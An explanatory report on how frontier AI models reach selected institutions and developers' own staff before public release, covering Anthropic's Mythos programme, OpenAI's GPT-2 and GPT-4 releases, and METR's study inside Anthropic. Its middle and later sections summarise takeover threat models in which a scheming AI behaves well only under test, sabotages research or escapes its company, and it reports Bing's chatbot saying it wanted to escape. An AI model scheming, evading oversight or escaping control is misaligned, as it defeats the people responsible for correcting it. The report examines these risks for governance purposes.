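# Frontier AI Inside Critical Institutions Before Public Release: Governance Gaps and Accountability

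## Why the most capable models may reach institutions before the public

In 2026, several developers of advanced AI began giving their most capable models to selected institutions before offering them to the public. In April, the AI company Anthropic gave the bank JPMorganChase and a group of technology firms an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work (Fortune, 2026). A second, larger group received it in June, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water and healthcare among that group's industries. The public could not buy the model, and outside researchers could not test it without Anthropic's permission. Many of the institutions also used it to write software patches, so their customers came to depend on code from a system that almost nobody outside the program could examine.

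### Terms and the usual order

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that developers have reached. Pre-release deployment is real use of such a model, by its developer or by selected outside organisations, before general availability or instead of it. Scanning a bank's live payment code with the model counts as deployment, while running it through a benchmark is only a test. Internal deployment is use by the developer itself. Under restricted access, outsiders can also use the model, but only if the developer or a government has selected or vetted them. General availability begins when any eligible customer can use the model without individual selection. In a staged release, the developer gives access to successively wider groups, with checks between them.

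Anthropic's releases in the first half of 2026 show the usual order:

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal deployment | Anthropic's own staff (first version of Mythos) |
| 7 April | Restricted access | About 50 selected partners (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | Wider restricted access | About 150 more organisations, once each met Anthropic's security requirements |
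| 9 June | General availability | Any eligible customer (Fable 5) |

The February date comes from AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post discussed below that argues against this order. Fable 5, the model in the last row, was the first Mythos-class model released for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It came with safeguards, meaning the training, filters, monitoring and account checks a developer uses to prevent harmful use.

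Even after general release, some institutions use a version of the model that the public cannot buy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also launched Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published in November, keeps this split. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

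### The case for restricted access

Developers defend restricted access mainly on security grounds. Mythos Preview can find zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. The same ability that helps a bank find flaws in its own systems would also help a thief find them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the page for its early-access programme, presents early access as a "head start" for defenders.

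Security researchers already gave defenders a head start by reporting flaws privately to the vendor and publishing them later, normally after 90 days. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that defenders need this time because an attacker only has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, and strike, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. AI is weakening the protection of private disclosure because many people with the same model can find the same flaw independently, and because the time needed to turn a published patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

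Landolt and colleagues therefore propose delaying the model's release instead of the disclosure of the flaw, and they analyze this as a game. The developer moves first and decides who gets a new model and when. A defender and an attacker then race over a set of flaws in rounds, and the model each side has determines its chance of completing a step. Once the attacker has a working exploit, each use does damage of d × (1 − c), where d is the damage when nobody has a patch and c is the share of users who have installed one. If both sides get the new model on the same day, both speed up, but the defender still has the longer path and can end up worse off than before. If neither gets it, neither moves ahead. Giving it to the defender first creates a capability gap, and in this game the defender's welfare depends on that gap, not on the level of capability the two sides share.

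This is the most developed formal argument for early access, and it has soft spots. Landolt and colleagues took the speed of each side from a panel of language models that estimated it, not from observed attacks. They also keep the attacker a generation behind for the whole window. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops that assumption. In Commey's model a window helps only if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers get a comparable model some other way (theft, copying, a rival's release) and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate μ per year, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years. The probability that the window works is then

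μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's baseline, attackers take a little over a year on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.95). If defenders need three months on average to install fixes (μ = 4), a three-month window works about 57% of the time and a six-month window about 74%. Even an unlimited window would work only 81% of the time, because some attackers find a substitute before defenders finish. These rates are assumptions, but they show that the value of a head start depends on how fast the chosen institutions install fixes. Early measurements are favourable. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* finds that flaw disclosures by firms with access more than doubled within six months, relative to Chinese firms.

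Restricted access also lets a developer identify its users, monitor them more closely and cut them off if necessary. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme between access for a small closed group and open sale. Individuals verify their identity, companies apply through a business route, and researchers who need the most permissive tools join by invitation. OpenAI later extended the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a general three-tier scheme based on the same idea. Anyone could use deliberately limited models, even anonymously; more capable models would require registration; and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, for vetted purposes, while the provider could monitor, throttle or revoke their access.

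Sometimes the safeguards for a wider release do not exist yet. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general access to Mythos-level capabilities would need safeguards that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had yet developed. One week later it released Fable 5. VKTR reported that the model's safeguards pass some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Either Anthropic finished the remaining work very quickly or it settled for less than it had described, and the dates alone are not enough to determine which. Willison, a software developer outside the programme, had accepted the original delay in April as a reasonable trade-off, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for when the reason for a delay no longer applies.

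Another reason, which has less to do with hackers, is the shortage of computing power, as the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* in May 2026. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but every additional user of a frontier model occupies scarce chips, so a developer that is short of chips gains less from new customers and has more reason to pick among them. Leicht expected today's capabilities to become cheap but the newest model to keep getting more expensive. Prices have since fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which developers bill) and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A list price is not the cost of running a model, and a developer may still ration access, but scarcity looks like a weaker reason than it did in May.

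The other reason to limit access is the risk of copying. In distillation, a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, owe part of their success to distillation. He doubts that anyone can recover the cost of research if rivals can copy the result within six months. Thieves might also steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from a badly secured data centre. Vetting customers and hosting sites makes both distillation and theft harder. Filters can provide some of the same protection, though. Fable 5 is on general sale and diverts some distillation requests to the older model.

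Leicht argues that these pressures reinforce one another, and that the US government, once it has a formal role, will use access for its own ends, including trade bargaining. He expects a queue, with US security agencies first, then trusted defenders (mostly American firms), then companies that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get the model inside limited products, and would get unrestricted use only after the next generation had entered the queue. Part of this happened in June 2026, when Washington stepped in to decide who could use Anthropic's models. But Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 for all users on the same day as Mythos 5.2 for approved ones, which is a much shorter wait than Leicht described, at least for work that the safeguards do not block.

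### The case against

Leicht does not welcome the future he predicts, and his first worry is about who will be left without access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described the original Glasswing group as 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, plus more than 40 unnamed organisations. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will likely need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had selected about 200. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) found no African institution among them and noted that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could change that. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues more generally that the defensive benefit goes to whoever can get, afford and operate the best systems.

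Restriction may delay small defenders more than serious attackers. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal a model, distil one or buy access through intermediaries, while a rural hospital will do none of these. In Commey's baseline, after a year of restriction such an attacker has a 61% chance of holding a comparable model, compared with 50% for an ordinary defender. This does not settle the case for release, because opportunistic attackers, whom Commey treats separately, lack the money and skill to find a substitute and would gain nearly the full benefit of a public model. Small defenders also benefit indirectly from restricted access when a large vendor uses it to fix a browser or an operating system, since the update protects everyone who installs it. Those fixes do not protect systems that a hospital or a local utility built for itself.

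Keeping a model closed also limits outside scrutiny. If closure is complete, a company can report that its model found thousands of flaws, but the public cannot tell whether the model reduced total security work or just moved it onto the people who maintain the code. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* calls this "measurement opacity". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did test Mythos Preview and found it to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. But companies grant such access at their own discretion. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a record of a May 2026 meeting of about 40 specialists at the British defence institute, calls current arrangements fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, without even a shared definition of "access".

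Early users may also gain a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners of Glasswing, and Leicht describes security start-ups finding only a narrow set of US corporations on the partner list. Anthropic limited its partners to defensive work and promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. Still, a security firm that spends months learning to use a better tool for defence is improving the product it sells. The size of this advantage is unknown, and the argument for it so far rests more on reasoning than on figures.

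The most far-reaching objection comes from AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, which warns that the gap between the systems companies hold and those they release could widen until neither the public nor policymakers can see the most capable ones. Voters and legislators would then be debating AI on the basis of last year's products. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the research organisation METR in January 2025, had already argued that testing AI just before release is not enough. Such testing makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer.

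### The AI Futures argument

*Beware delaying public deployment* uses the same worry to argue against holding models back. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and concerns two dangers: an AI taking power for goals no human holds, and an AI taking power for a handful of people.

1. A company deploys a new AI internally. Staff use it, and it carries out AI research by itself, but the public has no access.
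2. That research produces a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If its goals conflict with human control and it is capable enough, it takes over at this point. If not, the company sets it to work on research and the cycle repeats.
4. The disaster therefore happens after a public release, but its cause lies earlier, because the AI that did the research determined the goals of the one that followed.
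5. A safety check just before public release comes too late. A system that capable might behave well only under test, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release, or escape from the company, and competition would push the company to release it anyway.
6. Delay meanwhile has costs of its own. Society has less time to understand and react, fewer people hold the best tools, and outside safety researchers cannot study or use them.

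AI Futures Notes argues that nobody should delay public deployment without also slowing development and internal deployment. Giving selected partners access would still miss most of the benefits of a public release, in its view. Ideally, a company with a model that can nearly or fully automate AI research would reverse the usual order and release it to the public before using it for its own research. The AI Futures Project is not calling for faster development, and in July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

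The best reply is that a head start helps defenders in the weeks right after a release, when they may face attacks such as a wave of break-ins at hospitals and water companies. In the model of Landolt and colleagues, a same-day release to everyone gives defenders no relief from such attacks. AI Futures Notes judges that Mythos posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, but a wave of break-ins would matter even though it falls well short of a global catastrophe. AI Futures Notes concedes much of this. It rates delay as good against misuse in the near term, unclear in the medium term, and probably bad in the long term. It also describes a harm from release that may be larger than misuse, which is that other companies can distil a public model or use it to speed up their own AI research, leaving everyone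 less time to prepare. It allows that delaying public release could be a useful first step towards slowing development.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Landolt and colleagues defend a temporary window for one kind of danger, while AI Futures Notes warns of a lasting gap between what a company uses and what the public knows. A window of a few months with a fixed end would serve the first purpose without adding much to the second problem, provided the developer did not spend those months using the model to build the next one. Practice in 2026 looks weakest on that condition. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for six weeks before the first outside defenders did. AI Futures Notes plausibly claims that public release makes society better prepared, but supports this with a scenario rather than evidence from past releases.

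### Four accountability questions

Both sides of this dispute assume that somebody can set the timing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks who that is. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome, and it adds that those people must answer for failing to do so. A right to warn or to publish a report is not enough. Independent evaluators of frontier models therefore have little control in this sense, because they can look and warn but cannot stop anything. This definition raises four questions about pre-release deployment.

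- Who chooses the users? In June 2026 the US government cleared a limited group, expected to exceed 100 organisations, to use Mythos 5, and Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, noted that it had not publicly detailed how it was selecting them.
- Who can inspect the deployment? Singapore's monetary authority called in the heads of major banks over the risks from Mythos, but a minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to the model, as ORF Middle East recounts.
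- Who can stop it? A US order of 12 June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, and University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) treats such withdrawals as a threat to British infrastructure that relies on American models.
- Who answers for harm? If a bank installs a patch that an unreleased model wrote and payments fail for a day, the loss could fall on the bank, the developer, the agency that approved the access, or the customers.

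## Early partner releases from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Developers were choosing their first users well before 2026. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, but the purpose of early access changed between the two releases. In 2019 OpenAI gave access to research groups that studied the model, and in 2023 largely to companies that built products on it. One of those companies, Microsoft, also gave users an early version of GPT-4 before the safety review that should have come first.

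### GPT-2: release by size

GPT-2 generated text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code, and give researchers a paper and a much smaller model. It feared that people would use the full version to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and fake social media posts.

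OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some other groups would be able to rebuild the model, but that withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. The company promised to return to the question in six months.

MIT Technology Review dates the term "staged release" to May, when OpenAI revised its stance on withholding the full model and began publishing progressively larger versions.

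| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper and withheld the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two largest versions with selected partners; published samples of the model's output |
| August | 774 million | Published early partner results and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Published a tool for detecting GPT-2 text |

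OpenAI's first posts put the three smaller versions at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and the company later corrected the count.

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would publish something similar, how people were already using the small model, and how much demand there was for good uses. It then relied more on outside research, and by August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect GPT-2's output after fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material.

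The Cornell work had the clearest effect on the release. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure overstates what the model could do unaided. OpenAI wrote that this research made it more cautious. Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72, and the full model 6.91. Because the full model was barely more convincing than the 774-million version, which was already public, OpenAI became more inclined to release it.

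The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts would mislabel 50,000 in every million. OpenAI published the full model anyway, partly to help others build better detectors.

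In the technical report it published alongside the August release, OpenAI mainly concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating because they had helped it anticipate malicious uses. In November it added that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of such evidence only weakly supports the method, because GPT-2 may not have been very useful to criminals, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

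The delay also depended on other groups' restraint, since any group with a similar model could have ended it early by releasing that model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release the large version, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of a similar model called GROVER. By November, others had published larger language models, and OpenAI finished its staged release mainly as an example for the field.

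### Structured access

Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, it could not take them back. Anyone could copy the model, retrain it and run it without OpenAI's knowledge. In the following years, researchers developed an alternative called structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets people use the model through an interface, under conditions it can enforce and change. OpenAI sold its later models this way.

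Structured access only works while the weights stay private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, describes a case where it failed. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

The approach also leaves the developer to choose its own examiners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted that an outside auditor who publishes unflattering results may fear losing early access to the model. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, decide who gets early access. A neutral board would also bring in a wider range of users and so uncover uses the developer had not thought of. By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI had a board for reviewing releases, but it was a joint body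 with Microsoft, which was also the most important early user.

### GPT-4: release by partnership

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the system card, the safety document it published with the model. It announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the seven months between, OpenAI gave early versions to specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks so that they could look for dangers, as Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) describes. Besides these testers, other outsiders were already putting the model to real use.

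Microsoft had the earliest access. Its head of search, Jordi Ribas, said OpenAI shared a "game changing" successor to GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022, according to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it was "early" summer, which would mean that Microsoft saw the model before training had finished. The two companies also had close financial ties. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, and Fortune (2023), drawing on documents about the deal, described OpenAI as in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" until Microsoft had earned back more than it invested.

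On launch day, OpenAI named other organisations that were already working with GPT-4. Mobile Magazine's *OpenAI launches its new multimodal AI GPT-4* lists Morgan Stanley, Stripe, Duolingo and the Government of Iceland, and Fortune (2023) adds Khan Academy.

| Organisation | What it used GPT-4 for |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Answering questions and holding conversations in the Bing search engine |
| Morgan Stanley (bank) | A system, still being built, to find information in company documents for its financial analysts |
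| Stripe (payments) | Scanning business customers' websites and summarising them for support staff |
| Duolingo (language lessons) | Two features in a new paid subscription |
| Khan Academy (education) | A tutoring assistant |
| Be My Eyes (app for people with impaired vision) | Describing images |
| Government of Iceland | Helping to preserve the Icelandic language |

Most of these uses were modest. If Stripe's summary of a website was wrong, a support worker could check the website. Morgan Stanley's system put the model inside a large bank, but its task was to retrieve documents for professionals who could check them. This was very different from searching for software flaws, as in Project Glasswing.

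General users got GPT-4 on launch day through the paid version of ChatGPT, but without its ability to take images as input. Fortune (2023) reported that only Be My Eyes could offer that ability for the time being. OpenAI was therefore staging access to one of the model's capabilities as well as to the model itself.

The public learned least about Bing. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of its new search engine to a limited set of users. It told them that the model behind it was more capable than ChatGPT and GPT-3.5, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4 Powered Bing Chat Still Crazy?*, but did not name GPT-4. Five weeks later, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft disclosed that preview users had been talking to an early version of it. Many people had assumed this, according to GeekWire, but nobody had confirmed it.

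The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, argued with some of those users and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly and warned it of the risks of launching a chatbot built on the unreleased GPT-4 too early. Microsoft went ahead. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to withhold the model, which would have been awkward with billions of dollars of Microsoft's money at stake.

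### The test in India

Another early use of GPT-4 became public in June 2024, when Roose (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI who later founded the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Microsoft had a deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. In 2022, he said, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board later learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, but did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

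Microsoft denied this at first. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. After the article appeared, Shaw said that Bing had in fact run "a small flight" (a trial on a limited share of users) that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He added that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later. Only the updated article includes this reversal. The copy in the NZ Herald still carries the original denial.

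Microsoft has therefore confirmed that it used the model without prior review. Kokotajlo's further claim that the board knew and did nothing rests on his account alone. Nobody has published how many people took part or whether the trial harmed any of them.

Users in India complained in November 2022 that Sydney was rude, but their complaints do not establish which model they were using. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot of that name there since late 2021, before GPT-4 existed, so an older model could have written the rude replies. The complaints do undercut one defence of the 2023 launch. After the exchange with Roose, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, said that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) showed that users outside the lab had run into similar behaviour months before the launch. Microsoft either missed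 their reports or failed to fix the problem in time.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the Indian deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days in November 2023. That board governed the company and was separate from the deployment safety board. Altman reportedly never told the nonprofit board about the test, although Windows Central notes that OpenAI's lead lawyer disputed the allegations.

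The safety board came up again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to AI Directory's summary of her deposition, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had excused a later model from the safety board's review. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But the case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so the verdict did not decide who had bypassed the safety board or why.

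### What changed between the two releases

OpenAI chose the early users of both models, but for different purposes. Each GPT-2 partner had a research question, and OpenAI published the answers while it was still deciding on the next stage, so outsiders could challenge its reasoning before the full model was out. With GPT-4, access followed commercial relationships, and the main safety findings appeared on the same day as the model. By then Bing had been running on it for five weeks. OpenAI also disclosed less about the model itself, withholding GPT-4's size at launch after announcing GPT-2's exact size at the start.

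The advantage of the later approach was that GPT-4 stayed on servers that OpenAI and Microsoft controlled, so when Bing produced bad responses, Microsoft could restrict it for all users. Nobody could have done that for the copies of GPT-2 that people had downloaded. But this control helped only if the companies were willing to use it, and a partner with a product to launch had reasons to hurry that a university did not.

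No law governed early access to either release. General rules such as consumer protection law still applied, but no regulator had to approve the partners, inspect the model or be told about a trial. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* describes companies hiring outside testers "in the absence of actual regulation". The review that Microsoft skipped in India in 2022 was voluntary, and the company faced no known penalty. In 2023 Smith assured the public that Microsoft had thoroughly assessed the technology behind Bing before releasing it. Semafor paired this assurance with an objection from the ethics consultant Reid Blackman, who said that the practices expected of firms like Microsoft could cost them a great deal and that no law required them. The EU, California and New York have since passed laws that impose some duties on developers.

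## AI companies as the first users of their own models

The developer of a frontier model is nearly always its first user. Staff use the model to write code and run experiments, and increasingly let it do research by itself. An AI company therefore depends on an unreleased model much as a bank in an early-access programme does, except that the company also sets the terms of its own access.

### What makes internal use different

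*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) is a paper from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. It identifies three ways internal deployment differs from a product launch. The internal version may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than the version on sale. Some employees, and possibly other AI systems, have access that no customer has. The company can also use the model for unusually valuable work, above all the research that produces the next model.

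Using models to automate AI research gives companies a reason to keep their best systems to themselves. Skilled AI researchers are the scarcest labour an AI company employs, and a company that automates their work can pull ahead of its rivals, then use the better model to extend its lead. Stix and colleagues expected some companies to sell less of their most capable technology as a result, and to use some systems only internally. They could not establish how carefully companies handled such systems, because in 2025 there was no public evidence either way.

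They concentrated on two dangers. One is loss of control through a "scheming" system, one that secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company that had not noticed the scheming might assign the system to AI research, even safety research. The system would then have computing power, access to code and a role in designing its successor, and nobody would be looking for sabotage. The AI Futures Project starts its argument against delaying public release from much the same sequence.

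The other danger is that the people in charge gain too much power. If one company's AI research speeds itself up, the company could acquire capabilities that no government knows about, and Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or suddenly. Both dangers are still hypothetical. Stix and colleagues deliberately left out more ordinary problems, such as an employee misusing an internal model, which could happen with much less capable AI.

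They recommend several layers of protection, on the theory that each will have holes:

- Test for scheming before internal use begins, and put controls in place.
- Set rules for which employees can use the system, and for what.
- Have a technical team monitor internal use and a separate board oversee the decisions.
- Give cleared staff and government agencies a document describing the system's capabilities and safety measures before internal use.
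- Prepare emergency plans with governments in case the other measures fail.

This approach is modeled on the regulation of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where oversight begins before anything goes on sale. But Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to the companies themselves. They suggest that a government could offer access to energy and help with security in exchange for information. This might persuade a willing company, but it would not require any company to share information.

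### How wide is the hidden gap?

AI Frontiers made a similar case on national security grounds. It cited OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when the company held back another model that had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Internal models are the first to develop skills useful for hacking or designing biological weapons, so a thief could steal a model more dangerous than any the company sells. A compromised or unreliable model that helps build its successor could also pass on its flaws. Officials and outside auditors see only the models that companies release.

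How much this matters depends on how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The 2025 example shows a gap of some months in one skill, but it is little evidence of whether the mathematics model was better than GPT-5 at anything else. The 2026 case with the clearest dates is Mythos, which Anthropic's staff had 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5.

A 15-week gap matters more as research speeds up. If the pace of progress doubles, 15 weeks bring as much progress as 30 weeks did before. Brinsa (2026) made this point about oversight in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, arguing that the time between model generations could shrink while the company's lead over the people assessing its risks grows.

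Counting internal models also changes estimates of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models undercuts the argument, based on Anthropic's public models alone, that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including them also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, though this difference is small next to the uncertainty in either number. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users. That figure is loose, but it illustrates how a company can get more out of a model than the public can, even when both have the same one.

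The evidence therefore supports a gap of months between internal use and public release, at least at Anthropic, rather than the years that "hidden frontier" might suggest. The argument that officials cannot see what companies are using internally holds up better than the argument that the gap is large, because a company can train a successor model within a few months, before most legislatures can react.

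Public release also produces safety evidence that internal use does not. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because the model had been on sale for some time and nobody had reported it automating a whole field of research.

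### METR's look inside Anthropic

Evaluators usually see fairly little when they review a model before release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final text.

METR's study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research went much further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed it scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment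 but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, which neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance, as Brinsa notes. METR was studying Anthropic's records of its models and would have had trouble detecting errors or omissions in those records. During the study, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that gives METR "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six evaluators would get company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic would keep the right to require redactions.

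METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure best. AP (2026) left out this qualification when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

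The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. That might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

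METR also guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. The 80% figure is the most important number in the study for the risks of internal deployment because it estimates how much a company's models are already contributing to their successors, but it is also among the hardest to check.

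Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out what a doubling would mean for the researchers themselves. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Her calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Progress in AI comes from more training compute multiplied by better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve at more than twice the old rate for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses two to three times.
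2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power is fixed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore increase by 2² to 3², or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

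Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's result but only weakly confirms it. METR had warned in its review of the February risk report that people answer such surveys poorly, and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption in the second step. If labour matters more than computing power, a much smaller increase would be enough.

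Readers cannot settle these questions from the published study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up, its analysis of possible bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

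Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing methods for faster AI research would help competitors speed up, which is what worries people about the study's findings. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given deletion serves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators are supposed to solve this problem by seeing what the public cannot and reporting reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but a second team still has no way to check the work.

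### A threshold met by expectation

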